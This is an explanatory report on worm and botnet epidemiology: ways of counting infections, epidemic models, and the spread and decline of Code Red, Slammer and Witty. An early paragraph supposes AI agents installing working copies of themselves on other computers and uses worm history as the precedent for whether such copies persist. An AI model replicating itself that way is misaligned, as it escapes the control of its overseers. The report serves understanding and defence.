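# How computer worms and botnets spread, fade and persist

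## What worms and botnets are and how their size is measured

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network without human help. A botnet is a set of infected machines that one operator controls remotely. Some worms build botnets as they spread, including Conficker, which began infecting Windows computers in November 2008. Others have no remote operator, and many botnets grow without a worm, for instance through malware (malicious software) hidden in pirated games.

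Some self-spreading programs, such as Code Red in 2001 and SQL Slammer in 2003, peaked within hours and then faded. Others have kept infected populations for years, such as Conficker and the descendants of Mirai, a botnet program for routers, cameras and similar devices. The difference depends partly on the programs and partly on the machines they infect, including whether anyone maintains those machines. AI agents that can install and run working copies of themselves on other computers now raise the same question of whether the copies would fade or persist, and the record of worms and botnets is the obvious precedent.

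### The basic terms

A host is any machine that malware can infect. Hosts include personal computers, phones, home gateways and the small computers in household appliances, according to *Recommendations for the Remediation of Bots in ISP Networks*, a guidance document for internet providers (Livingood, Mody and O'Reirdan, 2012).

Worms and viruses both copy themselves, and specialists have disagreed about how to distinguish them. In *The Internet Worm Incident* (1991), Spafford defined a worm as a program that runs on its own and can pass a fully working version of itself to other machines, and a virus as code that adds itself to another program and runs only when that program runs. Fred Cohen, who first formally defined the term "virus", wrote an early one of this kind for a security seminar in 1983. In *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), GAO, the audit agency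 of the US Congress, identified the essential difference as whether a person is needed to spread the program. A worm spreads by itself, while a virus needs someone, usually unwitting, to pass it on. This second distinction matters more for questions of speed and decline, since a program that spreads only when someone opens a file depends on how quickly people open it.

The incident that prompted both documents remains the standard example of self-propagation. On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert T. Morris, a student at Cornell University, released a program onto an internet of some 60,000 computers. On each machine it entered, a 99-line starter program connected back to the machine it had come from, fetched the main program and ran it. The main program listed other machines within reach and tried to plant the starter on each of them. According to Spafford's chronology, the worm was on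 a machine at MIT at about 6 p.m., at Stanford by 9 p.m. and at more than a dozen institutions by midnight. The worm could check for copies already running on a machine, but one copy in seven skipped the check, so copies accumulated until some machines could do nothing else. Administrators had cleared most sites within two days, but network monitors recorded infection attempts until early December.

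Livingood and colleagues use the word bot to mean a program that performs tasks under the command of a remote administrator. The word also commonly means the infected machine itself, which is more convenient for counting. An Android device infected with BADBOX 2.0 is a bot in this sense. Criminals route their traffic through the device, which makes the traffic appear to come from its owner's home. All the devices infected with BADBOX 2.0 make up the BADBOX 2.0 botnet.

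Command and control is the operator's channel to the bots. It may consist of servers, domain names or a network in which the bots pass messages to one another. Early operators often used Internet Relay Chat, a text-chat system, and defenders could cut off the whole botnet by finding and closing the chat server. Conficker was harder to cut off because its first versions generated 250 new domain names each day and tried to contact them, so the operator had to register only one to issue new instructions.

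Defenders who worked out the list could register the names first. A domain captured this way points to a sinkhole, a server that defenders run to receive the connections infected hosts would otherwise make to the botnet's operator. The hosts remain infected. Shadowserver's *Sinkhole Event and HTTP Event Reports March 2022* (2022), a guide from a non-profit security foundation, describes taking over domain names as the usual method, though defenders can also redirect traffic inside the network or insert themselves into a peer-to-peer botnet.

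A patch is a software update that closes the flaw a worm uses. Microsoft issued one for the flaw behind Code Red on 26 June 2001, sixteen days before the first version of the worm appeared. Cleanup is the removal of malware from an infected computer. Shadowserver's *Qakbot Historical Bot Infections Special Report* (2023) describes a cleanup in August 2023, when the FBI deleted the Qakbot malware from victims' computers under a US court order.

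Removing a worm and patching the flaw it used are separate steps, and either can happen without the other. Code Red was memory-resident, meaning it lived only in working memory, so a reboot removed it but left the flaw open. Moore, Shannon and Brown report in *Code-Red* that on 19 July 2001 so many infected machines were searching for victims that many computers caught the worm while their owners were installing the patch. More deeply rooted malware is harder to remove. Livingood and colleagues caution that attempts often fail or only partly succeed, and that the owner of a games console or smart appliance will probably need the manufacturer's help.

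### What it means for malware to last

When people say a worm "died out", they may mean a single infection, an infected population or a lineage of code. An infection ends when someone reboots, cleans or discards the host, depending on how the malware stores itself. An infected population ends only when no host still carries the malware, so it can outlast any single infection if new ones keep replacing the old. A lineage is a malware family and the variants that programmers build from its code. It can continue after the original population is gone because anyone who has the code can start a new population.

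Whether a worm has died out often depends on whether the question is about one machine, the infected population, the code or its descendants. Rebooting a server in July 2001 cleared it of Code Red, but other machines were still infected, and an unpatched server could soon be reinfected. Conficker's last new variant in the timeline in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) dates from April 2009, and the attackers later abandoned the botnet. Yet *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* estimates that nearly a million machines were still infected about six years after defenders had taken over the botnet's domains. The *Sinkhole HTTP Events Report*, a page from the Irish government's cyber security centre (NCSC Ireland), includes MooBot, a botnet built on a variant of Mirai, in its list of infections reported from sinkholes. Mirai's code can therefore remain in use even if no machines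 are still infected with the original program.

### Instruments for counting infections

Nobody can count every infected machine, because most owners do not know their machines are infected and operators rarely disclose how many they control. Estimates have been weak since the Morris worm, which press accounts said had infected about 6,000 computers. GAO reported that this figure came from an estimate that the worm had infected 10 percent of the machines at MIT. That percentage was then applied to the whole internet, although other sites had different proportions of vulnerable machines. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network put the total at 1,000 to 3,000, and no official count ever resolved the difference.

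Later researchers had a better instrument, the network telescope, which is a large block of internet addresses with few or no real users. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to contact these addresses, so most of the traffic they receive is stray or hostile, including probes from worms that pick their targets at random. For Code Red, Moore and colleagues relied mainly on a block covering 1/256 of all addresses under the internet's then standard numbering system. They counted an address as infected once it had sent at least two probes to machines that did not exist, which helped screen out traffic with forged sender addresses. An infected machine sent about 11 probes a second, and one reached the block roughly every 23 seconds, so the telescope could register a new infection almost at once.

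A network telescope records only the probes that a worm sends to the telescope's own addresses. CodeRedII, an unrelated worm that used the same flaw as Code Red in August 2001, sent only one probe in eight to a fully random address and aimed the rest at networks near its host. Moore and colleagues did not have the contents of the probes, so they could not separate CodeRedII's victims from Code Red's. Conficker also searched unevenly. *Conficker/Conflicker/Downadup as seen from the UCSD Network Telescope* (Aben, 2009) found that the worm's random scans reached only a quarter of the telescope's addresses, probably because of a programming error. A telescope receives no such probes from a bot that does not search for new victims.

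A sinkhole instead detects bots when they try to contact their operator, so it works even for malware that has stopped spreading. It logs the source address and time of each connection. But it covers only botnets whose domains or other channels defenders control, and it misses hosts behind a firewall that blocks the outgoing connection. According to Shadowserver's *Sinkhole HTTP Events Report*, the logs also include some uninfected visitors, such as security researchers and web crawlers.

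Honeypots are decoy machines or programs that imitate a vulnerable host to attract attackers. They can capture the malware itself, which helps researchers trace its lineage and spot new variants. They are less useful for measuring size, because a handful of decoys attracts only a sample of the attackers. Asghari and colleagues list honeypots, sinkholes and spam traps among the sources that national anti-botnet centres use to find infected customers.

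Aben compared the addresses seen by a telescope and a sinkhole on a single day, 25 January 2009. The telescope recorded 1.27 million addresses sending the kind of probe that Conficker used, and the sinkhole logged 1.51 million addresses. Only 580,722 addresses appeared in both sets, fewer than half of either. Some of the probes may have come from other malware, and some of the sinkhole's visitors may not have had Conficker. A filter between a host and one of the instruments would also hide the host from that instrument alone, and a web proxy could make a bot appear at the sinkhole under another machine's address. Aben inferred that the number of infected hosts missing from both sets could be significant.

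In rare cases investigators obtain the operator's own records. The FBI acquired a copy of the Qakbot database, which listed more than 700,000 separate infections between July 2019 and August 2023. The database is probably a better source than any outside observation, but the figure is a four-year total and does not show how many machines the operators controlled on a given day.

### Why an address is not a machine

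Telescopes and sinkholes both record internet addresses, and counting addresses can overstate or understate the number of infected machines. Many providers use a system called DHCP to lend a customer an address for a limited time and later assign another, so one infected computer can appear in the logs under several addresses and be counted more than once. Network address translation, or NAT, can make the count too low. A router using NAT presents all the machines behind it as a single address, so ten infected computers in an office may look like one.

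Code Red's second outbreak shows how large the first error can be. Moore and colleagues saw about two million addresses transmitting the worm between 2 and 16 August 2001, but only 143,000 in the busiest ten minutes. The total was fourteen times the peak, which could in principle have meant that the worm infected a huge number of machines, each for a short time.

To find out, the researchers compared the total number of addresses active in each small network over the whole period with the largest number active in any two hours. If machines had kept their addresses and stayed infected, the two numbers would have been about equal. They were in some networks, but in many more the total was far higher, up to fifteen times the two-hour maximum, as expected if the same machines kept returning under new addresses. Most of the two million were therefore very likely the same machines counted again.

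The figure of 143,000 is also inaccurate, because it leaves out some infected machines. Many of the hosts seem to have been office computers switched off in the evening, so no ten-minute window could include them all, and machines behind shared addresses were missing from both counts. The researchers tried to identify shared addresses by their unusually high rates of probing, but computers and connections varied so much in speed that the method worked only in blatant cases. They concluded that address counts do not accurately measure a worm's spread over periods longer than 24 hours.

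The distortion also varies from country to country, which skews comparisons of how well countries clean up infections. Asghari and colleagues note that an internet subscriber in the Netherlands could keep the same address for months, while in Germany the address typically changed every 24 hours. They counted Conficker addresses in February 2011 over windows from three hours to a week, and the German total rose much more steeply than the Dutch one as the window widened. By the sixth day most infected machines had probably appeared at least once, and the daily count was stable, so the new addresses that kept appearing mostly belonged to machines already counted. A weekly count would have made Germany look worse than the Netherlands only because of how German providers assigned addresses.

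To correct for this, the researchers used the average number of distinct addresses per hour. This understates the total because it misses machines that are switched off or silent during the hour, but it largely removes the effect of changing addresses and still allows a fair comparison of rates of decline. They found no equivalent correction for shared addresses. In India, whole providers appeared to put their customers behind shared addresses, so the researchers dropped the country from the analysis.

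Address counts become far more inflated over a year. The Conficker sinkhole logs held 223 million distinct addresses for 2009, against 1.51 million in Aben's sinkhole data for one day that January. Published botnet sizes often omit the information needed to judge such gaps. NCSC Ireland states that Necurs, a spam botnet, controlled more than nine million computers at its height, but doesn't give the period over which they were counted. NCSC Ireland's figure of nearly three million sinkholed BADBOX 2.0 devices is a running total since March 2025, and the number active on any one day could be much smaller. A size is usable only with its unit (addresses, machines or recorded infections) and its time window, so this report gives both for every size from this point on.

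## How a worm grows, saturates and either dies out or settles

Epidemiologists had equations for the rise and fall of infections long before computer worms existed, and researchers have applied them to malware since 1991. The simplest model, which assumes that a worm picks its targets at random, describes the rise well but doesn't include a decline. Models that do include one differ mainly in what they assume happens to a host after someone removes the worm.

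### Logistic growth

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, derived the basic equation for Code Red. N is the number of vulnerable hosts, and a is the share of them that the worm has infected at a given moment, so the number of infected hosts is N a. K is the number of vulnerable hosts that one infected host can find and infect per hour at the very start, when nearly all the others are still uninfected. Later, some of the hosts it finds already have the worm. Only a fraction 1 − a of its finds are new infections, and its rate drops to K (1 − a). Multiplying the number of infected hosts by that rate, and dividing by N, gives the growth of the infected share:

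da/dt = K a (1 − a)

While a is small, 1 − a is close to 1 and the infected population grows exponentially, doubling every ln 2 / K hours. The factor 1 − a then acts as a brake. When half the pool has the worm, each infected host causes new infections at half its original rate, and at 99% it manages a hundredth. The solution is an S-shaped curve known as the logistic curve, in which T is the time when the worm reaches half the pool:

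a = 1 / (1 + e^(−K (t − T)))

Staniford and colleagues simplified their model by treating N as fixed, which ignores patching, newly installed servers and machines that people switch off at night. They also gave every host the same K, whatever its processor or connection, and assumed that an infected host stays infected.

K itself depends on how fast the worm searches and how common its victims are. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002), in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, report that Code Red ran 99 searches at once and that each waited up to 21 seconds for an answer. If hardly any address answers, that comes to about 4.7 new addresses a second, or 17,000 an hour. With 360,000 vulnerable hosts among some 4.3 billion possible addresses, roughly one attempt in 12,000 succeeds, so K should be about 1.4 per hour. (The 11 probes a second that telescopes recorded probably include repeat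 requests to the same silent address.)

The size of the pool, N, has little effect on the timing if K stays the same. Shakkottai and Srikant show in *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms* that a worm takes on the order of ln N / K to reach a large share of its hosts, which is about seven hours for Code Red. A pool ten times larger would add little more than an hour.

### The fit to Code Red

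Moore and colleagues compared the logistic curve with the addresses they saw spreading Code Red on 19 July 2001. Their curve has a pool of 360,000 hosts, K = 1.6 per hour and a midpoint at 16:00 UTC. With those values, the infected population doubles about every 26 minutes early on and grows from 1% to 99% of the pool in just under six hours. The curve peaks at 2,400 new infections a minute, compared with an observed peak of about 2,000.

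Staniford and colleagues instead used the number of probes per hour that reached one organisation, the Chemical Abstracts Service. They preferred probes to distinct addresses because an infected host may take a long time to hit any particular small network, so a count of addresses there lags behind the real spread. Their fit gave K = 1.8, or a doubling time of 23 minutes. Serazzi and Zanero, in *Computer Virus Propagation Models*, give a doubling time of 37 minutes, or a K of about 1.1, which does not follow from either fit. Averaging over a longer stretch of the curve would give a longer doubling time, since growth slows as uninfected hosts run short, but they do not explain how the figure was obtained.

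The agreement between the two fits is good evidence for the first half of the curve. The data for the second half are weaker because at 16:30 UTC, close to the midpoint, a filter on a campus router cut off the full traffic records from Moore and colleagues' largest telescope, leaving only sampled records from it after that.

A logistic curve levels off and stays level. If nothing removes the worm, every vulnerable host eventually becomes infected and stays infected. Saturation therefore explains why growth stops, but a decline must have another cause.

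### Removal, immunity and reinfection

Two rates are enough for the simplest models with a decline. Let b be the number of new infections that one infected host causes per day when all other vulnerable hosts are uninfected. It is K under another name. Let g be the removal rate, the fraction of infected hosts that lose the worm each day. An infection then lasts 1/g days on average, and during that time one host infects b × 1/g others. This product is the basic reproduction number:

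R0 = b/g

A worm spreads if R0 is above 1, because each infection then causes more than one new infection on average, and dwindles from the start if R0 is below 1.

What happens next depends on whether a host can catch the worm again. In the SIR model (susceptible, infected, removed), which Kermack and McKendrick developed for human disease in the 1920s, it cannot. With s, i and r as the shares of hosts in the three states:

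ds/dt = −b s i

di/dt = b s i − g i

dr/dt = g i

The middle line equals i (b s − g), so infections increase only while s is greater than g/b. Each infection permanently reduces the number of vulnerable hosts, so s eventually falls below that level. The worm then declines until it is gone, and some vulnerable hosts are never infected. Zou and colleagues point out that this outcome depends on nobody adding new vulnerable hosts. If owners keep installing unpatched machines, s can climb back above g/b.

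In the SIS model (susceptible, infected, susceptible), a cleaned host is immediately vulnerable again. One equation is enough, because every host that is not infected is open to infection:

di/dt = b i (1 − i) − g i

The infected share stops changing when b (1 − i) = g, which gives

i = 1 − g/b

This level exists only if b is greater than g. Otherwise the only resting point is zero.

If b = 0.5 and g = 0.1 per day, R0 is 5 and the infected share in the SIS model settles at 1 − 0.1/0.5, or 80%. The share holds steady because each day owners clean 8% of all the hosts in the pool and the worm infects another 8%. An average infection lasts ten days. Doubling the removal rate to 0.2 lowers the settled level to 60%, and quadrupling it to 0.4 still leaves 20%. At g = 0.6, R0 falls to 0.83 and the worm dies out. In a pool of a million hosts with 80% infected, the number of infected hosts would halve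 within two days but take about four months to fall to one.

With the first pair of rates, the infected share in the SIR model peaks at about 48%, when only a fifth of the pool remains vulnerable, and then falls to zero. By the end, the worm has infected more than 99% of the pool at some point. The worm and the speed of removal are the same in both cases, so the worm dies out here instead of staying at 80% permanently only because removal also confers immunity.

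Patching a machine made it immune to Code Red, but rebooting it did not. Moore and colleagues speculated that the worm would have reinfected many rebooted machines if it had kept spreading past midnight. Zou and colleagues consider the SIS model unsuitable for a single worm because a host is more likely to be immune once its owner has patched or cleaned it. Märtens, Asghari and colleagues (2016), in *A Time-dependent SIS-model for Long-term Computer Worm Evolution*, in effect reply that immunity can lapse, because organisations routinely restore machines from old system images, which brings the flaw back. SIR is closer to the truth for hosts whose owners install patches and keep them installed, while SIS is closer for hosts that are usually just rebooted or reset.

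### Thresholds and networks

Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM brought the idea of an epidemic threshold to computer viruses in 1991. They used an SIS model on a random network, where a virus could spread only between linked machines. In the simplest version, which Märtens and colleagues restate, every machine has r links, the virus crosses each link at a fixed rate, and it persists only if r times that rate exceeds the cure rate. The threshold is again R0 = 1, with b now equal to r times the rate per link. As Serazzi and Zanero summarise the work, a virus spreads more slowly on a sparser network and is more likely never to cause an epidemic.

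Chance also matters near the start. With b = 0.5 and g = 0.1, an outbreak that begins with one host still fails one time in five (g/b), because someone may clean the first few hosts before they infect enough others. Once a worm has many hosts, the effects of chance average out. Zou and colleagues ran a simulated outbreak 100 times in a pool of a million hosts, starting each time with ten infected, and the highest and lowest curves never differed by more than 0.23% of the pool.

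Kephart and White's follow-up, *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), compared the theory with incidents in a large, stable sample of PCs. Only a small fraction of known viruses had appeared in real incidents, partly because many were below the threshold. Those that did spread did so more slowly than exponentially, which Kephart and White attributed to people exchanging software mostly within local groups.

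The viruses that survived remained a puzzle. In an SIS model a virus can stay at a very low level only if its rate of spread is barely above the threshold, and it seems unlikely that all long-lived viruses had such a rate. In *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (2001), Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani analysed reports of 814 viruses from February 1996 to March 2000. Many viruses vanished within two months. The rest disappeared slowly, even though antivirus software was usually on sale within days or weeks of the first report. Their characteristic lifetime was about 14 months for viruses that infected document macros or a disk's boot sector and six to nine months for those that infected program files.

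Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani traced the puzzle to the structure of the network. In a scale-free network, most machines have few links and a small number, the hubs, have a great many. A virus that reaches a hub gains so many routes onward that, in a large enough network, the threshold disappears and the virus can survive at any rate of spread, however low.

A virus that spreads slowly relative to the cure rate can survive in a scale-free network, but only in a small share of machines. In the network studied, where machines have six links on average, the settled infected share is approximately 2e^(−1/(3λ)), where λ is the rate of spread per link divided by the cure rate. A virus with λ = 0.1 persists in roughly 7% of machines, and one with λ = 0.05 in about a quarter of 1%. If every machine had exactly six links, a virus would need λ above 1/6, or about 0.17, to survive.

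Later work has narrowed the result. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani themselves found, in *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks*, that the usual threshold returns when machines with very many links are rare enough. The 2007 survey *Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks* describes further studies of how the threshold depends on a network's finite size and on which machines tend to link to which. It also cites a simulation in which immunising 20% of the hubs in a growing network prevented infection.

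The result also applies much better to email viruses than to worms such as Code Red. An email virus spreads through address books, so hubs matter. These worms could contact any reachable address directly, so the simple well-mixed equations are the better starting point for them.

### Rates that change during an outbreak

Treating b and g as constants causes trouble even within a day. On 19 July 2001 two networks, each covering 1/65,536 of all internet addresses, recorded fewer and fewer Code Red probes between about 20:00 UTC and midnight. Zou and colleagues proposed two causes. People patched, filtered or disconnected machines in growing numbers, including machines that were not yet infected. Meanwhile the flood of probes overloaded some routers, and this slowed the worm's own search. (Congestion had a similar effect on Slammer in 2003, whose recorded probes fell away from the logistic curve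 after about three minutes.)

In their model, b shrinks as the number of infected hosts rises, and people patch uninfected hosts faster as news of the worm spreads. The number of active infections then peaks and falls, as the probe counts did. According to the model, Code Red had infected only about 60% of vulnerable online servers by 19:00 UTC, whereas Staniford and colleagues had concluded that it was close to saturation.

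The 60% is a model output that nobody measured. Zou and colleagues chose the parameters to match the observed curve, and Serazzi and Zanero find it unclear how Zou's group arrived at the equation for patching. As evidence of removal, Zou's group cites a graph by Moore and colleagues, which it reads as showing that more than 150,000 of some 350,000 infected addresses had become inactive before midnight. Moore and colleagues describe only "a few" machines as patched, rebooted or filtered during the day, and report that most of the infected addresses that stopped did so in the final hour. The worm stopped spreading from a host when that host's clock reached the 20th, so fast clocks could explain some of these stops.

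Office computers being switched off for the evening could also explain the decline. It ran from 4 p.m. to 8 p.m. on the US east coast, and about 44% of the infected addresses were in the United States, so the switch-off would have taken many of them offline. Countermeasures and congestion probably contributed to the drop in July, but the data do not show how much.

How fast a countermeasure spreads can matter more than its initial scale. Shakkottai and Srikant modeled a worm like Code Red against a fixed set of patch servers, each able to deliver 300 patches in the time one host takes to infect another. About 200,000 hosts would still be infected after roughly seven hours, and clearing the worm would take about 25 hours. If every patched host instead passed the patch on, at twice the worm's rate of spread, infections would peak at around 1,000 and end in about five hours. A fixed set of servers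 delivers patches at a constant rate while the worm grows exponentially, so most of the damage is done before the servers catch up.

### What the fitted numbers mean

A curve can fit the data closely even when the explanation drawn from it is wrong. When Code Red resumed on 1 August, Staniford and colleagues fitted K = 0.7, under 40% of the July value. Since K is proportional to the number of vulnerable hosts, they inferred that owners had fixed more than half of them in the meantime. But Moore and colleagues counted about 275,000 infected addresses that day, 77% of the total for 19 July, and their survey of July's victims found that owners had patched only about a third before the worm returned. The lower K must have had other causes as well, but the fit cannot identify them because K combines search speed, congestion and the number of vulnerable hosts.

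The difficulty becomes severe over years. Märtens and colleagues fitted epidemic models to the Conficker sinkhole logs from February 2009 to September 2014. An ordinary SIR model with four parameters accounted for about 99% of the variation in the worldwide curve. So did a five-parameter SIS model, in which the removal rate could change over time. In the SIR model a cleaned machine can never be reinfected, whereas in the SIS model it always can, and the worldwide total was not enough to tell which was right.

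The estimated rates were unstable too. Märtens and colleagues modelled the changing removal rate with increasingly complex formulas. From the simplest formula to the third, the estimated infection rate fell from 23.5 to 12.0, then 7.3 per observation period, although the second and third fitted about equally well. Raising the infection and removal rates together gives much the same curve. They also had no reliable figure for the number of vulnerable machines, so to fit the model they assumed that Conficker had infected 90% of them at its peak. Any estimate from the model of the share of machines still infected once the worm settles would depend on that assumption.

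Märtens and colleagues conclude the same about their own work. They say such models help people reason about countermeasures, but that it is nearly impossible to draw security lessons from the fitted values with confidence when many combinations of values produce similar trends. They call for separate measurements of the hidden quantities. Asghari and colleagues used the same logs but avoided the problem by fitting a purely descriptive curve, with one piece for growth and another for decay. Other complications need separate models, such as two-strain models for worms that compete for the same hosts.

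### Saturation, burnout, extinction and endemic equilibrium

The equations distinguish four outcomes. In saturation, growth ends when few vulnerable hosts remain uninfected. Saturation does not require removal, and a saturated population can stay at its full size indefinitely.

Burnout is a fall in activity from its peak to a small fraction of that level within days or weeks. It happens only if infected hosts are removed or something else stops their activity, and it can begin well before saturation. In the SIR example above, with b = 0.5 and g = 0.1 per day, the infected share falls to a hundredth of its peak in about seven and a half weeks.

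Extinction takes longer. In a pool of a million hosts, the worm in the same example would take about another three months to lose its last infected host. During that time, the few hosts still infected can start a new outbreak if enough vulnerable hosts remain. Code Red returned on 1 August 2001 because hosts with inaccurate clocks had kept spreading it after the others stopped.

In an endemic equilibrium, new infections balance removals, so the infected population stays steady although its members keep changing. A worm can also persist for years without reaching this equilibrium. Suppose that a worm has stopped spreading and owners remove 1% of the remaining infections each week. Half the infections would remain after 69 weeks, and 7% after five years. All of these would be old, whereas the infections in an equilibrium like the SIS example are almost all recent. To tell the two cases apart,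 investigators need to know when individual hosts caught the worm.

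## Why Code Red, Slammer and Witty burned out quickly

Code Red, Slammer and the 2004 worm Witty, which attacked firewall software, all chose their targets at random. Each infected most of the hosts it could infect in less than a day, and its activity then fell within hours or days. The cause of the fall was different in each outbreak, and saturation alone cannot explain it.

### Code Red's built-in calendar

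The first version of Code Red appeared on 12 July 2001 and attacked web servers that ran Microsoft's IIS software. It spread slowly because its author had mistakenly given its random-number generator a fixed starting value, so every copy tried the same addresses in the same order. Each new copy therefore repeated attempts that earlier copies had already made. Moore and colleagues found 23 of their telescope's addresses near the start of the sequence, and each new victim probed all 23 within fifteen minutes. The first three machines that probed the telescope appeared nowhere in the sequence, so the researchers believe the attacker planted the worm on them to start the outbreak.

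A version with a random starting value began to spread at about 10:00 UTC on 19 July. It was otherwise almost identical to the earlier version, but the telescopes recorded more than 359,000 infected addresses in under 14 hours.

Both versions timed their activity by the infected machine's clock. They spread from the 1st to the 19th of each month, flooded a White House web server with traffic from the 20th to the 28th, and then lay dormant. So nearly all the probing stopped at midnight UTC on 19 July, when growth had slowed but not ended. The flood that followed did little harm. Moore and Shannon (2001) explain in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)* that the attack was very easy to disable because the worm aimed at the server's numerical address instead of its name and first checked that a web server was answering there.

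The programmed stop did not remove Code Red from any machine, and infected machines with wrong clocks restarted the outbreak on 1 August. Moore and colleagues saw new infections peak at 29,710 in the hour after 14:00 UTC, about a quarter of July's peak rate. New infections dwindled after 17:00 as the worm ran short of uninfected hosts, and the total reached about 275,000 addresses by midnight.

A few dozen stragglers may have been enough to bring back an outbreak of hundreds of thousands of machines. If K was 0.7 per hour that day and the worm reached half of the 275,000 at about 15:00 UTC, the logistic curve implies about eight active hosts at 00:00 UTC. If K was 0.6, it implies about 34. These estimates are rough because K probably changed during the day.

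### Slammer and the limits of the network

Slammer began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. It attacked Microsoft's SQL Server database software through a flaw that Microsoft had patched about six months earlier. Slammer was only 376 bytes long and fitted into a single packet that needed no answer. Each packet both searched for a vulnerable computer and tried to infect it, so an infected host could attack as fast as its internet connection allowed. Code Red had to open a connection to each target and wait for an answer before it could send its 4,000 or so bytes.

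Moore, Paxson and colleagues estimate in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the infected population doubled every 8.5 seconds (±1 second) in the first minute. But their K of seven infections per minute implies a doubling time of 5.9 seconds. The 8.5 seconds appears to be 1/K, the average time one host needed to infect another. Their doubling time for Code Red, 37 minutes, is also 1/K, for a K of 1.6 per hour, which probably explains the same puzzling figure in Serazzi and Zanero. Slammer was about 260 times as fast as Code Red by either measure.

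Slammer infected more than 90% of vulnerable hosts within ten minutes, according to the same analysis. The researchers estimated this share from the worm's total scanning rate because their monitors could not detect every infected host. Slammer's random-number generator was also faulty, and many copies cycled through a limited set of addresses that did not include the monitors. All the copies together still covered the whole internet, so the researchers could measure the total rate. They recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first 30 minutes and regard this as a lower bound.

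The worm's own scanning soon slowed it down. After about three minutes, its copies were sending a total of more than 55 million scans a second, and that rate abruptly stopped rising. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson, Savage and colleagues, 2003) puts the average early in the outbreak at about 4,000 scans a second per host. Divided among 75,000 infected hosts, the observed total is about 730 each, less than a fifth of the early average. The true figure was lower if more than 75,000 hosts were infected, and higher if some of the 75,000 caught the worm only after the third minute.

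Limited bandwidth accounts for most of the difference. A host with a fast network card could in principle produce over 30,000 scans a second, but all the machines at a site shared one link to the internet. Once the first copies had filled that link, further copies at the same site added almost no traffic. Some networks also failed completely under the load of 55 million 404-byte packets a second, or nearly 180 gigabits a second.

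Congestion limited Slammer's activity but did not cause its later decline. Even at the reduced rate, a Slammer packet reached any given address every 78 seconds on average, so an unpatched server that was online and reachable had little chance of escaping infection.

The congestion made the worm impossible to overlook and gave operators everywhere a pressing reason to act that night. Slammer had no code for stealing or destroying data, but its traffic led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures. In APNIC's *Slammer* (2023), John Kristoff, then a network operator at a Chicago university, recalls that a handful of infected machines filled the university's entire external connection.

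### Why the filter worked and why it came too late

Each packet carries a port number, which identifies the program that should receive it. Slammer's packets all went to port 1434, which SQL Server used for a minor lookup service. Within an hour, many sites had set their routers and firewalls to drop everything sent to that port. Existing equipment could apply this rule easily. Almost all the dropped packets came from the worm, because hardly anyone needed to reach port 1434 from across the internet.

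The flood subsided as more networks added the filter and disconnected infected machines. Adiscon's *SQL Slammer Lessons* reports that there was still a lot of Slammer traffic on 27 January, but no longer a critical amount. After nearly three days of disruption, Mikko Hypponen of the security company F-Secure told Datamation that it was over, adding that he hoped so.

The filters did almost nothing to reduce the number of hosts Slammer infected, because the worm had already reached nearly all of them. Even an operator who acted within an hour, which is extremely quick by ordinary standards, was about 50 minutes too late. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* raises the possibility that if Slammer had stopped scanning after ten minutes, it would have lain dormant on more than 75,000 machines, many of which defenders might never have identified. Operators could locate infected machines by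 the same flood of traffic that did the damage.

A similar filter against Code Red would have been much more disruptive. Code Red attacked through port 80, which also carries ordinary web requests, and a router that checks only the port number cannot tell the two apart. *Inside the Slammer Worm* warns that filtering such a port could cause more harm than the worm. Moore and colleagues report that some internet providers temporarily blocked port 80 traffic in both directions in 2001. Blocking incoming requests has little effect on home customers, since few run a public website, but blocking outgoing requests cuts them off from most of the web.

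### Witty and the destruction of its hosts

Witty started at 04:45 UTC on 20 March 2004. It exploited a flaw in firewall products from Internet Security Systems, only a day after the company had announced the flaw and offered corrected versions. Shannon and Moore (2004), in *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, observed 110 infected hosts in the first ten seconds. Only about 12,000 machines among 4.3 billion addresses were vulnerable, so a single copy could not have found that many by chance. The attacker must have prepared a list of targets or already controlled a group of vulnerable machines.

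From there the outbreak followed the usual S-shaped curve and peaked after about 45 minutes. Shannon and Moore estimate that Witty infected at most 12,000 hosts. Kumar, Paxson and Weaver (2005), in *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event*, found a subtle error in how the worm constructed addresses. Because of it, Witty could never reach about a tenth of the internet, and so about a tenth of the vulnerable hosts.

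Unlike Code Red and Slammer, Witty damaged the machines it ran on. Each copy sent 20,000 packets, tried to overwrite a random 65-kilobyte stretch of a disk, and began again. Kumar and colleagues found that it chose among eight possible disk numbers at random, so on a machine with one disk only about one attempt in eight would succeed. The average infected host sent 357 packets a second. At that speed, a single-disk machine would try to overwrite its disk about once a minute and succeed about every seven and a half minutes. A host on a slow connection, sending 60 packets a second, would succeed about every 45 minutes. Many overwrites probably hit nothing important, but any of them could damage a file the system needed. The hosts that spread Witty fastest were therefore likely to crash soonest.

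Half the hosts infected by Witty were inactive twelve hours after the start, a much faster decline than in earlier worms. Shannon and Moore attribute this primarily to crashes, with network filtering and cleanup as important secondary causes. Witty's varying packet sizes and random destination ports complicated filtering, although every packet had the same source port. eWeek's *Fast-Moving Worm Crashes Computers* gave the same main reason at the time, and also reported that a reboot appeared to remove the worm. Telescope data cannot show how much each cause contributed, because a crashed host goes silent in the same way as one that has been rebooted or put behind a filter, and the researchers had no separate count of ruined disks. Their ranking is reasonable, since the payload was certain to disable machines in time.

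Witty disabled its hosts much too slowly to protect other machines. At 357 packets a second, one infected host would find about 3.6 of the 12,000 vulnerable machines per hour at the start. If half the infected hosts went silent every twelve hours, an average infection lasted about 17 hours, and R0 was around 60. To stop spreading at all, Witty would have had to disable its hosts within about 17 minutes on average.

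### Why rebooting worked only after the traffic had fallen

In the epidemic equations, some causes of decline lower the infection rate, b, and others raise the removal rate, g. Congestion and filtering lowered b, although infected hosts kept sending. Code Red was programmed to stop spreading on a set date, which cut b to zero on every machine with a correct clock. Reboots, cleanup and Witty's disk damage raised g.

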